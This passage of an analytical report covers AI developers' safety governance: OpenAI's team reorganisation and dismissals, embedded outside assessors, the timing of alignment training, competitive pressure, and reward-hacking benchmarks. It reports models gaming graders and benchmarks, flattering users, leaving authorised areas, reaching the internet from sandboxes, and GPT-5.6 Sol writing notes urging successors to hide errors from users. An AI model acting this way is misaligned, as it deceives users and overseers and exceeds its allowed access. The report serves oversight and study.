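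*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

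Both accounts say the work is divided by subject, so part of the disagreement is about whether the result still counts as a team. Specialists may well understand their own areas better than a general team would, but there is a risk that nobody looks for problems that span several areas. For example, a model might learn to evade oversight in coding environments and later do the same in a cyberattack. In OpenAI's description, looking for such problems would presumably be Jain's job.

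Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the formal decision to approve or reject them. The group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions and may intervene.

OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that the company's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model and would receive regular reports on later models. The committee's independence is open to question. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of the company, counts only two directors on the OpenAI Foundation's 11-person board who don't also sit on the board of the for-profit company.

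These arrangements also apply more to releases than to training. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk process to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It applies that process to internal models only in some cases where a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI has since begun requiring a safety case for every agentic research workload, which extends formal review to work that these documents largely left to the research teams.

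### The October dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety and alignment researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says he was the main technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that examined the attack. The Indian Express (2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. In a letter to the Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, the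 three wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but it gave no details of the violations. It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

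Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The effect on other staff may not depend much on who was right. An employee who doesn't know which conversations broke the rules has a reason to avoid all such conversations, including useful ones. Written rules on what staff may share with assessors would help, and the researchers' letter asked for well-defined internal procedures for this.

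David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and the drafting of its current *Preparedness Framework*, resigned at about the same time. In an essay about the decision, quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to adopt the layers of redundancy common in those industries, so that a single human error can't lead to disaster. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct".

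Anthropic's dismissed flags illustrate what redundancy could achieve. In the earlier calculation, one reviewer wrongly dismissed 18 of 90 correct flags. If a second reviewer had to confirm each dismissal and independently made mistakes at the same rate, only about four faulty environments would get through. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a confusing environment is likely to mislead both reviewers.

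Robinson's concern about culture also appears in a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested the allegation yet.

### Access and the freedom to object

Safety staff who work closely with capability teams can influence a training run while it is still easy to change. They can read the transcripts, examine the graders and suggest a correction before training reinforces a bad behaviour thousands of times. Most of the in-loop measures described earlier would be hard to manage from outside the capability teams. A team that sees only the finished model can't repair a training environment and may not know which one caused the problem.

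But access doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, traces the Hugging Face attack back two months, to models in training that had found a way to reach the internet. It says a team at OpenAI noticed agents from different sandboxes communicating with each other. If that is right, the team had enough access to see a warning sign, but the attack still happened.

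Putting research and safety under one vice president might help with this. Glaese can presumably settle disputes quickly, and she may be able to assign capability researchers to safety work without negotiating with another department. But she is also responsible for research progress, so a safety researcher who objects to a training run is in effect asking her to delay her own programme. Much then depends on her judgement and on whether people feel able to appeal to someone above her.

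A developer could keep the benefits of integration by having safety staff work inside the capability teams but report to someone outside them, who would set their pay and could order a pause. Capability teams would still repair their own environments, since they know them best. This would cause more disputes, and some pauses would be unnecessary. Those drawbacks are probably acceptable, because the decision would otherwise be left to people whose own work would stop. But no public study compares how different team structures affect the models they produce, so this conclusion rests on reasoning about incentives and on a few incidents.

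### Embedded outside assessors

Outside assessors could provide some of the independence that employees lack. OpenAI can end an assessor's contract, but it doesn't control the assessor's career. In September, Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, matching an earlier pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations.

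The case for letting outside evaluators in during training is similar to the case for in-loop safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem because it arose much earlier. These tests also reveal little about whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments, or how it responds when the monitors find something.

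The table summarises the four assessments, based mainly on the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether training encourages this | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
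| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is most relevant to the rewards used in training. Its definition of subversion includes a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. Apollo will examine whether training gives models an incentive to do this. It will also look for subversion in evaluations and internal use, and ask whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

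UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, to investigate the incentive, Apollo will get relevant code and training data, records of RL runs with their rewards and any available reasoning, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. From these records, an assessor could find attempts in which a model hid an error or evaded a monitor, then calculate their advantages in the sense used earlier. If the average advantage was positive, training was reinforcing the behaviour. The assessor could then query successive checkpoints to see whether the behaviour had become more common.

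Two findings suggest that Apollo will find something. Its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as RL progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for. UA.News also mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, started writing notes advising later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

The terms restrict what Apollo can see and publish. Its access covers agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that follow-up questions about confidential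 information must go through OpenAI.

Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can publish information from staff interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to it or it is independently confirmed. Apollo may tell readers where these limits affected its findings, which should help them judge how far to rely on those findings.

Critics say this falls well short of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but points out that the assessors cannot see the company's Slack messages and that none of the studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is inside OpenAI.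 Balesni recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and says no colleague could explain why this was necessary after Altman's pledge.

Time and staff may limit the assessors as much as access does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as less reliable than human researchers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's account of the terms broadly agrees with the other accounts. Six people working for four months can do much more, though the records of a frontier RL run may still be far too large for them to read.

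The assessors also seem to have no power over training. The published terms let them examine and report on a training run, but list no right to change a reward or order a stop. Their influence will depend on whether OpenAI acts on their findings, and on how the public and regulators respond if it doesn't.

Google DeepMind has disclosed little about which of its teams are responsible for safety during training. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with AVERI, an auditing organisation, in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. Google therefore can't train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a model can't see which rewards were used to train it, so the method complements embedded assessment but can't replace it.

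MINT Lab reports that from January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. These audits could fill the gap that Mowshowitz identified if they check whether developers follow their own safety rules during training.

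## Why might a developer leave alignment to the end?

A developer can have sound engineering reasons to leave alignment to the end, since a separate stage is easier to organise than safety work spread through a long capability run. It may also do so because rivals are close and the release date matters. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason was decisive, since both lead to the same schedule.

### Working in parallel

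Reflection AI trained its first open-weight model, Beam, from two copies of the same midtrained checkpoint, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It trained one copy, the "agentic teacher", in coding, mathematics, web search and professional work, and the other, the "alignment teacher", in safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. It then merged the two through on-policy distillation, much as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V4's specialists.

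The two copies could train at the same time, so the alignment teacher was not strictly a final stage. But the arrangement has most of the advantages developers want from a final stage. The alignment staff don't have to wait for the capability staff, and a mistake by either group doesn't delay the other.

Mistakes also waste less compute in a separate alignment run. Reflection AI gave the alignment teacher shorter runs and had people check the results regularly, so it could adjust subjective criteria and catch reward hacks quickly. The RL campaign for Beam took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. If all of those were in use, throwing away one day of training would waste about 250,000 GPU-hours. A team that expects to need several attempts at an honesty reward would much rather make them in a small, separate run.

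The two parts of Beam were not fully separate, though. About 58% of the examples in the alignment teacher's fine-tuning data came from the agentic teacher's data, partly because sharing them made the later merging faster. Reflection AI also kept a safety measure inside capability RL instead of leaving all reward hacking for the alignment teacher to fix. On professional tasks, a judge looked for attempts to game the scoring criteria or manipulate the grader, and gave them zero reward.

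### Tracing faults and changing the rules

Suppose a developer runs the same honesty test before capability RL, after it, and after the alignment stage, and the scores are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.65. The alignment stage is the obvious place to look for the fault. If capability and alignment training were mixed in one run, coding tasks, safety tasks and reward weights would all affect the same updates, and the developer might have to repeat part of the run without one of them to find the cause.

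This works only if the test can detect the fault at every checkpoint, and tests with no obvious grader would have missed Hacker-Opus's misbehaviour.

Leaving alignment to the end also makes it easier to change how a model behaves. If a developer wants more detailed answers about medication, or has to comply with a new law on products for children, it can return to the finished capability checkpoint and repeat only the last part of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training. It could hardly have done this if every update had required a new capability run.

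But some habits are much harder to change late than others. Reflection AI models how a behaviour spreads during RL with the equation

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, L is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The remaining term, g, measures how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, and is negative if it earns less. A related equation for reward, with the constant fitted on one run, predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

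The factor π(1 − π) is largest when half the attempts show the behaviour, and very small when nearly all of them do. RL needs some good attempts to reinforce, and a model that almost always cheats provides few. If g stays constant, the equation implies that reducing a habit from 99% of attempts to 50% takes about eight times as long as reducing it from 90% to 50%. A final stage can therefore change a rule about medication quite easily, but may be slow to remove a shortcut that capability RL has rewarded for weeks. Fine-tuning on good examples first would help, since the model would then produce more good attempts for RL to reinforce.

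### Reusing the recipe and testing it alone

A developer with a small model, a large one and a coding model can apply the same alignment data, graders and tests to all three. This saves a lot of expert time, and improvements for one model can benefit the others.

The same alignment training may not suit every model. Anthropic's chat-based alignment training worked for models that mostly chatted but not for models that used tools. The examples may also need rewriting for each model, because unfamiliar text seems to cause much of the capability loss in safety training. Reflection AI often generated alignment examples from Beam's own earlier checkpoints. A developer can reuse that procedure for another model but would have to generate new data.

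A separate alignment stage is also easier to test. Reflection AI commissioned 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, on versions of the alignment teacher as well as the finished model. It used the failures from earlier rounds to improve the training. If the testers had had to wait for the finished model, they would have had less time to influence it.

Good results on one component do not guarantee a good model. The finished Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over several categories. But when an outside evaluator gave it a hacking exercise that required leaving the authorised area, it left in four of five attempts. It stayed inside in all five attempts at a version it could solve within the rules. The samples are very small, and the cause could lie in the agentic training, the merging or the alignment teacher itself. Whatever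 the cause, testing how well the alignment teacher refuses requests would not have revealed the problem.

### The stage before the deadline

Delays in earlier stages can reduce the time left for the final one. Suppose a developer has 60 days before a release and plans to spend 48 on capability RL, then 12 on alignment. If capability RL overruns by 10%, it takes another 4.8 days. If the release date is fixed, alignment loses 40% of its time.

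The developer may also choose to let capability RL continue. Reflection AI found that Beam's abilities kept improving as it added RL compute, with no sign of a plateau. When a few more days will reliably raise benchmark scores, the developer can easily take them from the alignment stage, whose benefits are less certain. Safety tasks inside the capability run are harder to cut, because the model has already trained on most of them by the time the schedule becomes tight.

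A developer could protect the final alignment stage by fixing its minimum length in advance and delaying the release if capability RL overruns. Whether the developer would keep to this rule depends on how much it would lose by releasing later.

### Why competitors may underinvest in safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how competition can lead companies to spend less on safety than they would like. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper starts with the ordinary reasons to make a product safe: customers prefer safe products, courts award damages for unsafe ones, and regulators may ban them.

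They argue that each of these incentives is weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Developers and regulators also find the risks hard to measure. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and some of it could be too large for any company to pay for. Governments may struggle to write good rules for a technology that changes quickly, particularly if companies can move elsewhere.

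Competition makes matters worse if finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. A company that cuts safety work to move faster improves its chances of finishing first, which gives its rivals a reason to make cuts as well. If they all do, their relative positions are about the same as before, but every system is riskier. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that they had all been careful.

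Suppose, for example, that a safety measure is worth 1 unit to a developer after subtracting its cost, mainly because it prevents later failures. Gaining a lead over the rival is worth 3 units, and falling behind loses 3. The table shows what the developer gains or loses.

| | Rival uses the measure | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses the measure | +1 | −2 |
| Developer skips it | +3 | 0 |

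Whatever the rival does, the developer is better off skipping the measure. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had used it. This happens whenever the measure is worth something to the developer but less than the competitive advantage of skipping it. The break-even rule discussed earlier doesn't include this advantage, so a measure can pass that test and still be skipped.

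Companies in other industries are also rewarded for speed without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of drug companies, and think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make them bear more of the cost of failure. They also caution that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They treat companies as purely profit-seeking only to examine a bad case, and warn that assuming this could help to make it true.

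### In-loop measures under competition

The argument applies especially to safety measures inside capability RL. A team that removes a faulty coding environment may see a lower benchmark score this week, but nobody sees the benefit, which is that a later failure doesn't happen.

Customers can't see most of this work either. Anyone can ask a model for dangerous instructions and check whether it refuses, so refusal training in a final stage gives the developer a result to show. A buyer has no comparable way to check whether the rewards used in capability training were sound. Competition may therefore favour late safety measures with visible results, as well as affecting how much safety work developers do. This is an inference from the theory, and no study seems to have tested it.

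Outsiders have even less influence than customers. The organisations that Claude models broke into during evaluations had no say in how Anthropic trained them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made it too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer review gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

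OpenAI had made several changes, including new ways to use memory, more recent data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. It initially judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

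Testing parts of a training recipe separately has a serious weakness, because changes that pass alone can fail together. As an invented example, suppose the original rewards score an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.08. The honest answer still leads by 0.12 after any one change, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and RL begins to reinforce it.

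The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to launch the update despite these impressions because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

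The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick recovery is a point in favour of late, modular training, since OpenAI had an earlier version ready and didn't need to repeat any capability training.

The review shows how a decision can go wrong when the evidence for launching is favourable numbers and the evidence against is an expert's unease. An alignment researcher who wanted to delay a run because of a few worrying transcripts would face the same imbalance. The review mentions no deadline or competitor, so it doesn't show that OpenAI launched because of a race.

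OpenAI said it would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even without precise measurements. It had previously used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. In September 2026, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found such problems, which suggests its release standards had become stricter.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

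Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it changed this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued, much in line with the theory, that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped is less able to do safety research on the strongest models. The developer that stopped would be like the one in the example above that uses the measure alone and loses 2 units. Askell and colleagues also cite earlier economic work in which a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows, so it makes some sense to tie the commitment to the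 size of the lead.

The weakness is that the commitment no longer applies when competition is closest, which is when a developer has the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead, and a company under pressure might judge it too small. But the old pledge concerned safeguards for dangerous models and barely addressed value drift during RL. The weaker commitment also did not stop Anthropic from voluntarily pausing parts of its training later in 2026.

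### Commercial reasons to prevent reward hacking

Developers also have selfish reasons to protect a model's values during training. A customer who asks for working code doesn't want a program that only passes the tests. MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes reward hacking as a known frustration for users. In the outside tests of Beam, the model adopted an insecure fix from an internal forum in six of 44 attempts because the fix passed the tests. A business that used such code could suffer a security breach long after the task seemed complete.

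Serious incidents can also stop training runs, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so even a company that mainly wants to move quickly has a reason to fix its environments.

Market incentives do not push developers to prevent every fault. Developers have more reason to prevent cheating on code than to prevent flattery, because users notice and complain when code fails. Many users liked GPT-4o's agreeable answers, and their ratings helped to cause its flattery.

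Benchmarks can also reward cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, for deliberate cheating, such as finding the reference solution in the project's version history. It compared each developer's models on the tasks they had all passed. The share of tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. In the OpenAI comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 68% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra on none.

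Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. A buyer who looked only at the number of tasks passed would have thought the newer model was worse. Anthropic released it anyway, but a developer that cared mainly about leaderboard rank would have had a reason not to fix the cheating. The Scale AI researchers did not standardise the test conditions, so part of the drop could have other causes.

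### Gray Swan's comparison

Public safety rankings could counteract this by making cheating visible to buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic took an early step in 2025, when they tested each other's models for sycophancy, sabotage and other problems. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies had concerns about the results and warned that the tests were artificial. Anthropic has since tested models from six developers, including its own, for misbehaviour in simulated agentic work.

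In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. The table shows some of its reward-hacking results, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
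| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

The test has 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated attempts. Gray Swan also ran the outside tests of Beam, where it tried most of the scenarios that Reflection AI reports five times each. If it did the same here, 0.8% would mean one hack in 125 attempts and 4.1% would mean about five, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance, although Flash is one of Google's lighter models and GPT-6.2 Astra is a flagship.

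In the Beam tests, the model could complete each task honestly or cross a stated line, for example by shipping insecure code, leaking a secret or harming other users of a shared service. It never crossed the line in some scenarios but did so in four in five attempts in another, so Beam's average depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Some of these scenarios also test caution more than honesty towards a grader.

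Other benchmarks give different rankings. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found the highest rate, 76.1%, in Claude Opus 4.6 and the lowest, 20.8%, in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated, while the worst of the 13 models, from DeepSeek's R1 family, cheated in 13.9% of cases. Both tested older models than Gray Swan did, so their results don't contradict its ranking, but they show that a developer's position depends on the test and the model version.

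Luo and colleagues found little or no cheating in slightly earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives some independent support for the low cheating rates among the top models. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Gray Swan has close ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI came first in the ranking. Gray Swan's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

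Gray Swan (2026) says that developers include its benchmarks in their safety evaluations before release, so a company that has used similar tests for months may have learned to do well on them without improving its model's behaviour as much elsewhere. Testing models on scenarios that no developer has seen would help to settle this. Simple favouritism towards clients and partners is a less plausible concern, because Google DeepMind and xAI did badly, and so did Nvidia, which is helping Gray Swan to develop 12 new benchmarks.

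Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". In the earlier example, skipping the safety measure would remain attractive unless a bad ranking lost the developer more than 2 units in sales or reputation. It is too early to say whether buyers will care that much. The tracker also ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first for resistance to hidden malicious instructions, so a company can advertise whichever ranking suits it.

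### Accords and common standards

An agreement between developers could reduce the advantage of skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if they all cheat. They add that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else.

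In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could help the companies trust one another by giving each some evidence that the others were keeping their promises. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation.

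Common training standards could be more specific. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) summarises OpenAI's initial guidelines for frontier training runs, which cover approvals, audits, pauses, the ability to roll a run back, and pre-mortems, in which staff argue in advance about how the run might fail. If such rules applied to every leading developer, none would fall behind the others by following them, which is partly why OpenAI has called for common standards.

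The industry disagrees on how far such rules should go. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes government-mandated regulation and sees AI safety as an engineering problem. Nvidia's platform, which has more than 100 industry partners, puts enforceable limits on what agents can reach. These limits may prevent a good deal of harm, but they don't correct a reward that leads a model to cheat.

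A standard's content could therefore influence when developers do alignment work. If it covered only containment and release tests, developers would have a reason to concentrate on those and leave training rewards alone. To encourage safety measures during capability training, it could require developers to review a minimum share of their RL environments and report how often models cheat in them. It could also set a minimum length for any final alignment stage, so that a late capability run would delay the release instead of shortening the safety work. Auditors would need access to training records to check compliance.
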